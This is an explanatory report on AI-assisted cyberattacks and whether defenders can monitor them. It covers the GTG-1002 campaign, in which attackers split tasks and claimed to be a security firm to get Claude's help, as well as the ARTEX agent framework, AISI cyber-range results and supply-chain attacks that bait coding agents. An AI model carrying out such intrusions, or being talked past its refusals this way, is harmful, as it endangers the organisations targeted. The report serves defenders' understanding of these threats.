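# AI-assisted attackers and whether defenders can monitor activity at machine scale

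## What are AI-assisted attackers, and what would defenders have to monitor?

An AI-assisted attacker is a person or group that uses an AI model to help break into computer systems. The model may do as little as answer a technical question or as much as carry out most of the break-in. Some attackers are criminals after money, and others work for governments. Defenders protect an organisation's computers and the software it depends on. They also use AI, mainly to read records of computer activity that are far too long for a human team to read.

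People who discuss AI-assisted attackers often conflate the claim that attackers will routinely use AI with the claim that defenders, using AI of their own, can monitor everything that matters. On the first claim, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, a forecast that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in May 2025, rates it almost certain that AI will keep making parts of an intrusion more efficient, and that attacks will become more frequent and intense as a result. Governments have started to plan on something like the second claim. The news site Futurescot reported that the NCSC has set out a vision of "blue" AI agents that detect and contain breaches at machine speed, and according to Just Security, the US cyber strategy pledges to adopt AI agents quickly to scale up network defence.

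Evidence for the claim about attackers does little to support the claim about defenders. AI could become routine in attacks while monitoring stays patchy, and monitoring can fail for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a company keeping no records. Attackers and defenders also build their tools differently, according to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), which compared 47 offensive and 35 defensive AI systems. Most of the offensive systems run without human approval, while most of the defensive ones keep a person in charge of decisions. The claim about defenders is also harder to establish, because an attacker needs only one unwatched route, though most routes into a company pass several people who could notice something.

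### How much of the attack the AI does

The phrase "AI in the loop" can mean anything from asking a model one question to automating nearly all of an attack, and writers describe the same case in different terms. In August 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that a criminal had used Claude to break into networks and extort the victims. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, an essay by Heather Adkins, Gadi Evron and Bruce Schneier on Schneier on Security, describes this as automation of "the entire cyberattack process". Anthropic later wrote that people were still directing those operations. It helps to separate four degrees of AI involvement.

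The lowest level of AI assistance is advice, where a person asks a model how something works, reads the answer and does everything by hand. Defense One's *AI can now power every stage of a cyberattack* (2026) describes this as the usual pattern two years earlier, when hackers used chatbots to translate technical material or find out why their code would not run.

The next kind of assistance is generated code or text, such as a script or an email that tricks its reader into giving up a password, which the attacker then runs or sends themselves. The quality varies a great deal. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* mentions a tool that offers criminals malicious code for as little as $300, and notes that the output of such tools often contains serious errors and still needs an expert to make it work. But Defense One reports that the security company Check Point examined a sophisticated toolkit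 for controlling infected computers and
found that one developer had produced its roughly 88,000 lines of code in under a week with a commercial AI coding tool. Check Point had at first taken it for several months of work by a team.

At the third degree, an AI agent runs single phases of the attack. An AI agent is a model that uses tools and takes many steps towards a goal without a person specifying each one. A person might have it map a target's network, then read the results and decide what to do next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) described this division of labour as dominant in February 2026. People split the operation into pieces and stepped in when the AI lost track of where it was or could not recover from a simple error.

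At the highest of the four degrees, an agent runs most of the operation while people choose the targets. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented example. A group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state picked about thirty organisations and built an agentic offensive framework, which is software that lets a language model use hacking tools to carry out an intrusion largely by itself. The model, Claude, then inspected the targets' systems, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the work and that people made perhaps four to six decisions per campaign. The group got into a small number of its targets. Claude also invented some passwords and presented public information as secret, so someone had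 to check its results.

Some scales are finer than these four degrees. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), for instance, uses one modelled on the levels of driving automation, from no tools at all to a system that needs no human in any conditions. The four degrees are useful for monitoring because they leave traces in different places. When an attacker takes advice from a chatbot, the victim sees an ordinary attack. An agent that makes several requests a second may look unusual from inside the victim's network, but speed alone does not prove that a language model is behind it. In most of the cases that Check Point studied, the attacker's own mistakes or monitoring by the company that supplied the model revealed the AI's role. The victims' security tools seldom did.

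### How a change in code reaches its users

Many attacks target an organisation's systems directly, but others arrive inside software that the organisation already trusts. Programmers write only part of a modern program themselves and take the rest from packages, which are bundles of reusable code that other people publish. Each package may depend on further packages. Arafat (2025), in *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?*, counted these dependencies for 50 popular packages in each of ten programming ecosystems. In npm, the ecosystem for JavaScript, the average package depended on 31 others directly and another 53 indirectly. In Maven, the ecosystem for Java, it depended on about 5 directly and 75 indirectly, so a developer who picks five packages ends up trusting code from about 80.

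Developers download packages from a package registry, a public store such as the npm registry or PyPI for Python. The *Build* terminology of SLSA, a software security framework, defines a registry as the system that returns a particular file when a developer asks for a package by name. Publishing a new version changes which file the name leads to, so whoever can publish under a popular name decides what many computers will run. Anyone may publish on npm, which *Small World with High Risks* (2019) calls "open by design". It held just over 800,000 packages in February 2019 and more than 3 million by September 2024, according to *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025).

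A package's maintainers are the people with authority to accept changes to it and publish its releases. Open Source Security (2025) found that about half of the 13,000 most downloaded npm packages had only one maintainer. Some packages have none left. *Weekend at Bernie's* (2026) examined the 5,874 code repositories behind the most critical packages in sixteen package managers and classed 12.1% as dead, because their owners had formally closed them or nobody with authority had responded to anything in a year. Just under half were clearly active.

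A change usually starts when a contributor, who may be a stranger to the project, writes some code and submits it as a pull request, a proposed change that a maintainer can accept or refuse. If a maintainer accepts it, the change becomes part of the project's source code. An automated build then turns the source into a package, and a maintainer releases it under a new version number and publishes it to the registry.

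From there it can spread without anybody deciding to install it. Most npm projects ask for a range of versions of a package rather than one exact version. For example, "^1.2.0" accepts any version from 1.2.0 up to, but not including, 2.0.0, and npm picks the newest one that fits. He and colleagues point out that a malicious release spreads through the same mechanism that quickly delivers security fixes to thousands of projects. Projects can store a lock file, which lists the exact versions they last installed, but newer versions come in whenever someone regenerates the file.

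The people, code, build systems, registries and update channels together make up the software supply chain, and a supply-chain attack reaches its victims through it. SLSA's *Supply chain threats* lists a known attack on nearly every link. A contractor with legitimate access slipped a malicious change into the source code of SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency project. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders tampered with the build system, so the finished product was compromised even though its source code looked clean. At Codecov, an attacker used leaked credentials to replace the published file. A defender who inspected only source code might have caught the SushiSwap change but would have missed the other two attacks.

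Looking for signs that an AI wrote the code doesn't help much either, because AI authorship is now ordinary and is very weak evidence of intent. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reported that more than 40% of the pull requests in September 2026 on GitHub, where a large share of the world's programmers keep their code, began as drafts by AI agents, up from 17% in March. Projects accepted 1.3 billion pull requests in the year to that September.

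### What monitoring consists of

Monitoring begins with logs, in which computers record events such as a login, the start of a program or a connection to an outside address. A detector, which may be a fixed rule or a trained model, compares these events with signs of hostile behaviour and raises an alert when activity may be hostile. In triage, someone takes a first look at the alert and either closes it or passes it on for investigation, which establishes what happened and how far it went. Defenders then respond. The urgent part of the response is containment, which means stopping the intrusion from spreading, for instance by isolating a machine or revoking a password.

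In a large organisation this work belongs to the security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches its systems and handles alerts. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which junior analysts triage alerts, more experienced analysts investigate, and a third tier hunts for intrusions that raised no alert. Practitioners cited in the paper report that large companies record tens to hundreds of billions of events a day, from which detectors produce hundreds to thousands of alerts per shift. Nearly all of these alerts are harmless, because attacks are rare. Analysts who cannot keep up start to skim by severity score or write rules that silence whole categories of alert, and some alerts never get a decision.

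An attack can get through at any of these steps, because nobody recorded the activity, the detector missed it, an analyst closed the alert in error, or the response came too late. The claim that AI lets defenders watch everything that matters is therefore several claims, one for each step, and AI may do well at some steps and badly at others. For example, a model that reads every log entry is of limited use if nobody looks at its alerts until morning.

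Three kinds of organisation can run such a chain, and each has different records to work from. Registries have the packages and the accounts that upload them. PyPI took in more than 3.9 million new files in 2025 and processed over 2,000 malware reports, 66% of them within four hours and 92% within a day (PyPI, 2025). Registry staff can remove a bad package for everyone at once, but they can't see what it did on machines that had already installed it. The organisation under attack has those machines and can isolate them, but it knows little about where the attack came from or who else is affected.

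Companies that supply AI models can see an attacker's requests, sometimes before any harm has occurred. Anthropic noticed the espionage campaign in mid-September 2025 and over the next ten days banned accounts as it found them and warned affected organisations. The attackers had made the campaign harder to recognise by splitting the work into innocent-looking tasks and telling Claude that it was working for a legitimate security firm. Anthropic can also observe only the use of its own models. No supplier can see how an attacker uses a downloaded open-weight model, which is one whose parameters anyone can copy and run on their own computers.

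Suppose one volunteer maintains a small package called paper-dates, which formats the dates on invoices, and a freight company's software uses it. An attacker wants the company's passwords.

| Stage | What happens | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | An AI model writes a real bug fix, along with a few lines that copy passwords | The AI supplier, if the attacker uses its service and the request looks suspicious |
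| Pull request | The maintainer reads the fix in the evening and accepts it | The maintainer, or anyone else who reads the change |
| Build and release | The build system produces version 1.2.1 | Hardly anyone, since the package matches its source code |
| Registry | Version 1.2.1 becomes public | Registry staff and outside researchers who scan new packages |
| Automatic update | At 2 a.m. the company's server asks for "^1.2.0" and installs 1.2.1 | The company, if it records what its servers install |
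| Theft | The new code sends the server's passwords to an unfamiliar address | The SOC, through an alert about the connection |
| Break-in | The attacker's agent logs in with valid passwords | The SOC, from unusual logins; the AI supplier, if the agent runs on its service |

The maintainer has the best chance to stop this attack but is an unpaid volunteer who reviews code in the evening. If registry staff find and remove the package at 6 a.m., they protect every company that has not yet updated, but the freight company's passwords were stolen four hours earlier. Its SOC may well have received an alert at 2:01 a.m. An analyst who opens that alert at 9 a.m. can still isolate the server and change the passwords, but the attacker will have had them for seven hours.

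## Are attackers already working with AI?

Yes, attackers are already working with AI. Since the autumn of 2026, the evidence has come from governments and security investigators as well as the companies that sell AI. The FBI, the NCSC and Amazon have each described intrusions in which AI agents carried out much of the attack. It is harder to establish how common these intrusions are, because nobody counts all attacks and AI use often leaves no trace on the victim's systems.

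### What the NCSC expected

The NCSC's forecasts are a useful test of how fast attackers have moved because the agency made them before most of the evidence existed. In *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, it judged that attackers of every kind were already using AI to some degree, and that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks over the next two years. It also graded how much AI would help with each part of an attack, on a scale that rises from "minimal uplift" through "moderate uplift" and "uplift" to "significant uplift".

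| Part of the attack | Highly capable states | Other capable states, organised crime | Less-skilled attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying the target | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Tricking people, obtaining passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift, from a low base |
| Writing malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift, from a low base |
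| Moving between machines inside a network | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Taking data out | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The forecast was most clearly wrong about movement inside a network. In September 2025, within the two-year forecast period, attackers had Claude move through real networks by trying stolen passwords on one system after another, with little direction. The NCSC had also expected sophisticated uses to require good training data and expertise in both AI and hacking. It saw a "realistic possibility" that these requirements would matter less as better models spread, which is what happened. In the best-known cases since then, attackers have connected general-purpose models to existing hacking tools.

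The NCSC predicted more accurately in May 2025. It expected most groups to repurpose commercial and open models, and AI to speed up attacks on known flaws in systems whose owners had not installed the fix. Its boldest prediction was that "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" were unlikely up to 2027, so skilled people would have to stay involved. That prediction is harder to judge, because the answer depends on how strictly one reads "fully automated", "end-to-end" and "advanced".

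By spring 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was advising organisations to assume that their adversaries had capable AI. This was advice for planning, and observed attacks lagged behind it. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI could transform attack and defence within months. In July the NCSC had not yet detected an attack by a fully autonomous AI system, according to Expert Insights' *UK Announces AI-Powered "Cyber Shield" As Frontier Model Fears Escalate*. But Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered "Cyber Shield" for Defense* quotes the agency as saying that AI was already helping attackers to study targets and find vulnerabilities, and that some work had shrunk from weeks to minutes.

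### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Anthropic's account of a campaign it detected in September 2025 is still the most detailed description of an AI-run operation. The group behind the campaign, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, had targets that included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group used a framework that gave jobs such as scanning a system or checking whether a password worked to separate instances of Claude, so that each task would look innocent. Other software kept track of the attack as a whole.

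People kept the riskiest decisions. They approved the move from studying a target to attacking it, the use of stolen passwords to go further into a network, and the final choice of what data to take. In one of two examples Anthropic gives, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it and exploring the systems behind it, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving. In the other, Claude worked through a database for two to six hours, and the operator worked for five to twenty minutes. People therefore supplied between about 1% and 14% of the working time in these examples.

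This fits Anthropic's estimate that the AI did 80–90% of the work, which the company based on the speed, volume and pattern of requests. But the estimate covers hands-on work during the intrusions and presumably leaves out the weeks or months someone spent building the framework. It also measures how much work the AI did, not how important that work was, and ten minutes spent deciding whether to break into a government agency matters more than ten minutes of scanning.

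Anthropic considers Claude's errors, and the operators' need to check for them, a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. It confirmed only a handful of intrusions and doesn't explain why the other targets escaped. Claude's mistakes, the targets' own defences and Anthropic's bans could each explain some of the escapes, so the campaign is weak evidence of how often such a framework succeeds.

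Outside security researchers doubted parts of the account. Some complained that nobody could check it, and Anthropic's report names no victims and includes no network addresses or other technical traces that defenders could look for in their own records. Some doubted that Claude had worked so independently, because models often refuse requests or get things wrong. Others asked what the AI had added, since the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source hacking tools.

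Anthropic concedes that the tools were ordinary but draws the opposite lesson, that many more groups can do the same if ordinary tools are enough once an AI coordinates them. That is a reasonable answer about novelty, but it doesn't settle how much of the work the AI did, for which Anthropic's word is the only evidence. Anthropic also sells AI, and the same report urges security teams to adopt AI for defence. Still, few companies would choose to advertise a product by announcing that spies had used it against governments. The broad claim that a model can carry out most steps of a real intrusion has become much easier to believe since other people began using models this way in public.

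### ARTEX

In August 2026 an account called Autumn-27 released ARTEX, an agentic offensive framework, on GitHub. It was built for penetration testing, in which an organisation pays someone to attack its systems and report the weaknesses. The user describes a goal in words, and AI agents turn it into commands and run them. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'*, reports that the developer posted a statement on 8 October saying malicious actors had abused the tool. The developer, whom the Wall Street Journal had identified as a Chinese cybersecurity engineer, denied responsibility for their crimes and eventually took the code down.

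The withdrawal came too late to matter much. In an alert on 13 November the FBI listed modified versions, archived copies and a commercial edition, all still in circulation. The security company Censys found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels open to the internet and thought the real number of installations was probably much higher, because many would sit behind firewalls. (This is a count of installations. Some of them may belong to legitimate testers, and one installation can attack many targets.)

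GTG-1002, a well-resourced group, had to build its own framework, but a year later anyone could download one. The FBI warned that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations against several targets at once, with some intrusions reaching privileged access in under three hours. The NCSC now seems to have underestimated how much AI would help novices. In 2025 it expected AI to help them mainly with opportunistic information gathering and disruption.

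ARTEX works with almost any model, including Claude and OpenAI's GPT models, so an attacker banned by one supplier can switch to another's model and keep using the same framework. In the attacker-controlled installations that the FBI examined, Chinese models were the most common, especially DeepSeek's Flash models. They were cheap and capable enough, and they showed no observable guardrails when the attacker presented the work as penetration testing.

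Greig reports that ARTEX was implicated in several attacks on South Korean and Japanese financial institutions, which became national scandals in both countries, and cites the security company CrowdStrike's research on the South Korean case. Microsoft attributed a supply-chain attack on ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other organisations' computers, to Chinese state-backed attackers using ARTEX. The link to an intrusion at the European Commission in October is weaker, because Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, says only that ARTEX was "reportedly" behind it.

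Amazon's investigators reported that several groups with links to China were stealing credentials for AI services and using them to run AI that searched for more credentials, so the victims paid for the AI used in the attacks. Another ARTEX campaign used live deepfakes to try to get past identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges. CJ Moses, Amazon's chief information security officer, concluded that such frameworks had moved from experiments to sustained operations with minimal human intervention.

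The FBI widened its warning on 5 December. Its *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) describes ARTEX as one example of a broader shift and reports that attackers have run campaigns against several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October. Targets include government and law enforcement. "Super Intelligence" is the bureau's term for what other agencies call AI. The activity in the notice is more mundane than the term suggests: automated searches for exposed systems, rapid changes to failed requests, and large numbers of password guesses.

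### What changed in November 2026

British officials appeared to reverse their position within three weeks. On 3 November the NCSC launched its annual review by warning of a coming "unprecedented rise" in incidents. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, pointed to the flaws that AI was helping software makers find and fix. The project behind Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet, had patched more than a thousand in the previous month. But Martin (2026) noted in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in attackers exploiting such flaws. He had reported the same gap in September in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*.

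On 24 November the NCSC published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, which reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Organisations in several sectors were reporting incidents involving agentic offensive frameworks. ARTEX was getting the most attention, and the NCSC named five others.

Both statements can be true. According to the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the annual review covers the year to 31 August 2026, so it ended just as the rise began. Victims also take time to discover an intrusion, investigate it and tell anyone. The two statements also compare different things. On 3 November, officials were comparing exploitation with the large number of newly discovered flaws, while the later figure concerns attacks that used AI. If criminals who used to work by hand switch to ARTEX, AI-assisted attacks rise even when the total number of attacks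 stays the same.

The timing supports a real change. ARTEX came out in August, the NCSC dates the rise from September, and the FBI traces its campaigns back to at least October. Martin's account of the NCSC post gives no figure for the size of the change. Not all the incidents were serious. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some caused downtime and others gave attackers a foothold inside a network, from which agents or people could do more later.

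The NCSC's newest predictions already look cautious. In its annual review, it expected China and Russia to be using AI "routinely" in their cyber operations by 2028. It also thought it highly likely that someone would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by then. If Microsoft is right about ConnectWise, at least some Chinese state-backed attackers were running AI agents in live operations well before 2028.

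### What models can do in tests

Real attacks are reported only if someone notices them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, avoids this problem by building cyber ranges, simulated networks that an AI agent tries to break into. In earlier work, AISI measured how far agents got through a 32-step attack on a corporate network. When it introduced *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, a joint post with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), AISI described agents' progress on realistic attack scenarios as rapid.

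In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC. On 1 December 2026, it reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models had completed the hardest of these, Zero Energy.

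Zero Energy is the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has separate corporate, management and research sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and automated protection on its machines. AISI did not plant a route through it. The agents started with a network connection but no passwords, and had to gain administrative control of the research section. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the agents formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this kind of behaviour on its earlier ranges.

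*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 of its runs. The median run took 15.4 hours, much longer than the five in the title, and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every completed run, with a median of 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, from the previous generation, failed every time. A petty criminal could afford the median run with either of the newer models.

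AISI acknowledged that the test was easier than a real attack in several ways. It had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had no security operations centre and nobody, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion, so an agent could work for fifteen hours without interruption. Some Windows protections were off for technical reasons, and the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A misconfigured router also let the agents reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines.

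Other features probably made the test harder. The simulated company had no staff to trick and none of the forgotten old systems found in most real networks. AISI also thought that larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the results. It is hard to say whether these differences made the test easier or harder overall. The missing SOC matters most for monitoring, because the test leaves open whether defenders would have caught the agents in time. It does show that the best models can get through a hardened but unmonitored network on their own.

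The NCSC took the result seriously, arguing in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that the progress of such models changes the risk calculation for every organisation. However, the attackers the FBI studied mostly ran cheap DeepSeek models, and the test does not show that those models could do the same.

Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026. Most got in by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials, so an agent can evidently do damage with far less skill than Zero Energy requires.

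### What the sceptics get right

Much of the best evidence for a sceptical view comes from the NCSC itself. In November 2026 it said that none of the weaknesses under attack were new and that the agents' tools gave them "no new capability" beyond what a typical attacker already had. Standard security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The frameworks were noisy and therefore easy to detect, though the agency warned that future ones might be stealthier.

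AI has made it much more likely that somebody will exploit an existing weakness, even though it does not appear to have given ordinary attackers any new kind of attack. Many organisations have survived with a forgotten password or an unprotected service because no attacker had the patience to look for it. According to the NCSC, an agent can now find in minutes something that might have gone unnoticed for years, and can repeat the search across thousands of organisations with little extra effort.

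In 2024 the NCSC said that if attackers harnessed AI effectively, there would be more attacks, and they would be more complex and have greater impact. By the end of 2026 there was fairly good evidence that attacks had become more frequent. The evidence on impact was mixed, with a few serious cases among many smaller ones. Complexity had barely increased, at least in the attacks the NCSC described.

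People also still choose the targets. GTG-1002's operators chose theirs, and ARTEX starts from a goal that a person sets. This should reassure anyone worried about AI systems attacking on their own initiative, but it is less reassuring for a company wondering whether it will be attacked, because choosing a target takes very little time. When an operator spends only a few minutes approving steps in each intrusion, one person can run many intrusions at once, including against smaller targets that never justified a day of a skilled attacker's time.

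The sceptics' strongest objection is to the counts. The NCSC learns of attacks largely from organisations that report them, the FBI relies on reports and its own investigations, and Anthropic sees only the use of Claude. ARTEX is also unusually easy to recognise because some of its traffic contains its name. After weeks of headlines, a victim who finds that name in the logs will probably report an AI attack, whereas a year earlier the same victim might have reported an ordinary attack or nothing.

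But published cases also understate how many attackers use AI, because victims rarely learn that a criminal took advice or text from a chatbot. For the same reason, they overstate the share of AI-assisted attacks that are noisy and automated. The rise since September is probably real, but nobody has a good estimate of its size.

### Which degrees of AI involvement are established

There is no serious dispute that attackers use AI for advice and to generate code or text. The NCSC considered such uses widespread by January 2024, and they require only an ordinary chatbot. It is almost as certain that attackers use agents for single phases of an attack, since this was already the dominant pattern by early 2026.

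The evidence for attacks in which AI agents run most of the operation has improved the most. In November 2025 it rested mainly on one company's account of one campaign. A year later the FBI, the NCSC and Amazon had all described such attacks, drawing on different victims and records. Both criminals and state-backed groups are now known to use agents this way. It is not known whether such attacks make up one intrusion in five or one in five hundred.

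Nobody has documented an attacker's AI that chooses its own victims and completes an advanced attack without human help. The NCSC's 2025 forecast that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely up to 2027 has therefore held so far, but only narrowly. GTG-1002 attacked well-defended targets, but people approved each major step. Attackers using ARTEX have automated far more, but mostly against weaknesses that the victims could have fixed. On Zero Energy, the models completed an advanced attack without human help, but nobody was defending the network.

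## What does AI change in attacks on the software supply chain?

AI has made it easier to write malicious packages and make them look legitimate. It has had much less effect on how attackers gain the right to publish, and most of the largest attacks of 2025 and 2026 depended on that step. Attackers typically stole a credential or deceived a maintainer, then used ordinary software for the rest of the attack.

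Discussions of "AI supply-chain attacks" often conflate attacks that use AI with attacks that target it. In the first kind, an attacker might use a model to write the malware. The second kind targets coding agents, the software that people build them with, or the accounts used to pay for them, and the attacker may not use AI at all.

### Choosing a target

An attacker usually wants a package that many programs depend on and few people maintain. Registries publish most of the information needed to find one, including dependencies and maintainers' names, so a short script could rank candidates long before language models existed. AI could make the search more thorough, for example by reading everything a maintainer has written online or by searching public code for leaked keys. There is little public evidence that attackers have chosen packages this way, though outsiders would struggle to detect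 it.

AI has more clearly changed which software is worth attacking. In June 2026 Microsoft attributed an attack on Mastra, an open-source framework for building AI agents, to the North Korean group Sapphire Sleet (Palmer, 2026, *Microsoft Attributes Mastra AI Supply Chain Attack to North Korea*). *Software Supply Chain Threat Landscape 2026* (Malik, 2026), a study for the data security company Rubrik, reports that the attackers took over one maintainer's account and poisoned more than 140 packages. Software of this kind often runs on systems that also hold keys for paid AI services, which thieves can use or sell.

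### Getting the right to publish

To publish a malicious version of somebody else's package, an attacker needs a maintainer's credentials, control of the project's build system, or the unwitting help of someone who has either. *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks*, which Amazon Web Services published in July 2026, links Sapphire Sleet to attacks on four npm packages: typo-crypto in March 2025, debug and chalk in September 2025, and axios in March 2026. For debug, chalk and axios, the group tricked a trusted maintainer to gain access and then published an infected update.

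The investigators have medium confidence in this link, based on reused code, similar methods and traces of the servers that controlled the malware. They think the group practiced on typo-crypto, which had few downloads. The later targets were much more widely used. Axios has more than 100 million downloads a week, and the cloud security company Wiz found that the debug and chalk releases affected roughly one in ten cloud environments within two hours.

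AWS also discusses generative AI at some length in the same post, but those passages describe attackers in general and don't connect AI to any of the four attacks. Amazon's findings are therefore good evidence that a group can keep reusing a method that works, but weak evidence about AI.

AI could help attackers deceive people, as the NCSC predicted in 2024. *Amazon flags nearly 3,900 attempts by suspected North Korean operatives* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that people applying for jobs at Amazon under false pretences were using AI to make invented work histories harder to spot. Amazon's count of attempts had roughly doubled in a year. A developer hired this way may get access to code without breaking in, although Amazon counted job applications, not attacks on packages. Attackers can also win a maintainer's trust through months of useful work, as happened before the XZ Utils backdoor of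 2024.

### Did the LiteLLM attackers need AI?

LiteLLM is an open-source tool that lets a program send requests to many AI models. On 21 October 2026, its own release system published version 1.107.0, which stole passwords and keys from the computers it ran on. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026), written by two LiteLLM staff members, traces the cause in unusual detail.

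On 27 May someone at LiteLLM accidentally put a master key in a public file. Colleagues noticed quickly and removed the file, but nobody revoked the key. On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter a platform where LiteLLM ran AI agents. The platform held a GitHub access token so that the agents could submit pull requests. This token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and had no restrictions. The attacker used it to collect tokens from two engineers as well.

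LiteLLM normally required a special account, tied to a physical device in its office, to approve each release. It had relaxed this rule that same week to release fixes faster, so any two engineers could start and approve a release together. The attacker had several people's tokens and used one to start the release and another to approve it. Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's token would have been enough to remove the rule anyway.

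The bad version reached PyPI at 11:39 UTC. According to the timeline in The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), an outside researcher reported it 27 minutes later, and PyPI quarantined it at 13:23. Many users had already downloaded it. Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, and within roughly four and a half hours of the release the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud logins to see which AI models they could reach, as Martin (2026) reported in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. No organisation has publicly confirmed a breach that began with this release.

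Nothing in this attack required AI. Someone with the key and a good knowledge of GitHub could have carried out every step by hand. An AI agent may have found the key, which had been exposed for four and a half months, or sorted the stolen logins, but simple scripts can do both jobs.

AI mattered more on LiteLLM's side than on the attacker's. The company had given an experimental agent platform the owner's token, so anyone with the key to that platform could in effect do anything the owner could. Jensen and Wang also found that the attacker, after getting in, mainly looked for more tokens to AI services. A company that lets agents change its code has to give them some access, and if it carelessly gives them too much, a minor leak can let an attacker control a package that thousands of others install.

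Attackers had already compromised LiteLLM once, in March 2026. LiteLLM's *Security Update* connects that incident to an earlier compromise of Trivy, a security scanner, in which attackers stole credentials. Martin reports that investigators later linked the campaign to TeamPCP, a criminal group, and that Australian police charged two alleged members. LiteLLM tightened its release process after March, but the changes did not help in October, when the attacker used an old key to get in through the agent platform.

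### Writing the code and avoiding notice

The best evidence that attackers use AI comes from their code. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026), from the security company ReversingLabs, attributes a campaign called PromptMink to Famous Chollima, another group linked to North Korea. Over seven months the group published more than 300 versions of 60 packages, most of them posing as tools for cryptocurrency developers. In one package, the attackers forgot to delete an AI model's offer to obfuscate the documentation too.

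The group kept rewriting its malware as defenders caught up. It started in September 2025 with about 5 kilobytes of disguised JavaScript. In February 2026 it published a Python version and hid the JavaScript inside an executable file, which increased the size of one package to about 85 megabytes. Packages that large are easy to notice, so in March the group switched to compact programs written in Rust. Pezo found comments and error messages typical of AI-written code at several of these stages.

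A skilled team could have done all this without a model, and state-backed groups have skilled teams. AI probably saved PromptMink's developers time on each rewrite, which adds up over many rewrites. AI would be more useful to a criminal who doesn't know Rust.

The campaign's most effective technique, which had little to do with AI, was to split the attack between two layers of packages. Developers saw a bait package that did something useful and contained no malicious code, but it depended on another package that did the stealing. When npm removed one of the harmful packages on 7 October 2025, the attackers published the same code under a new name that day and pointed the bait package to it. The bait package kept its history and reputation.

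Amazon's investigators have seen other attackers spread a single malicious task over several harmless-looking packages. They also say that defenders used to be able to spot malicious packages by their thin documentation, broken English or code copied from earlier malware. These signs are now less reliable because a model can write thousands of lines of tidy, well-documented code around a backdoor and make every copy different. AWS doesn't measure how often attackers do this, although PromptMink shows that some do.

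AI cannot remove the harmful behaviour from malware. Malware that steals passwords still has to read them and send them somewhere, however well its documentation is written. Attackers also don't always need anything new. In September 2026, researchers at the security company Aikido found already documented malware in four new npm releases, which npm's scanning had missed (Woollacott, 2026, *Is Shai-Hulud back?*).

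### Bait for coding agents

Most victims of the attacks on axios, debug and chalk received an update to a package they already used. AI does not improve on that route, but it has opened another, because coding agents now choose packages for developers.

PromptMink is again the recorded case of attackers targeting AI. In February 2026 a project building an automated cryptocurrency trader accepted a change that added one of the campaign's packages and listed Anthropic's Claude Opus as co-author. A month earlier, a bot on Moltbook, a forum where AI agents post, had described creating a cryptocurrency with the help of the bait package, which had a function it needed. The attackers also used AI as a tool, by having a model write the packages.

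Pezo suspects that coding agents were the intended targets. He points to the number of packages and to documentation that promoted how well each one did its job, which could appeal to an agent looking for a close match. He also thinks the packages fooled agents more successfully than they fooled people, but two known cases cannot establish that. Agents' mistakes are easier to identify because a change co-written by Claude often carries a label, while a person who picks a bad package leaves no record of why. Agents also write a large share of new code, so some of them would have picked up these packages even if the attackers had targeted only humans.

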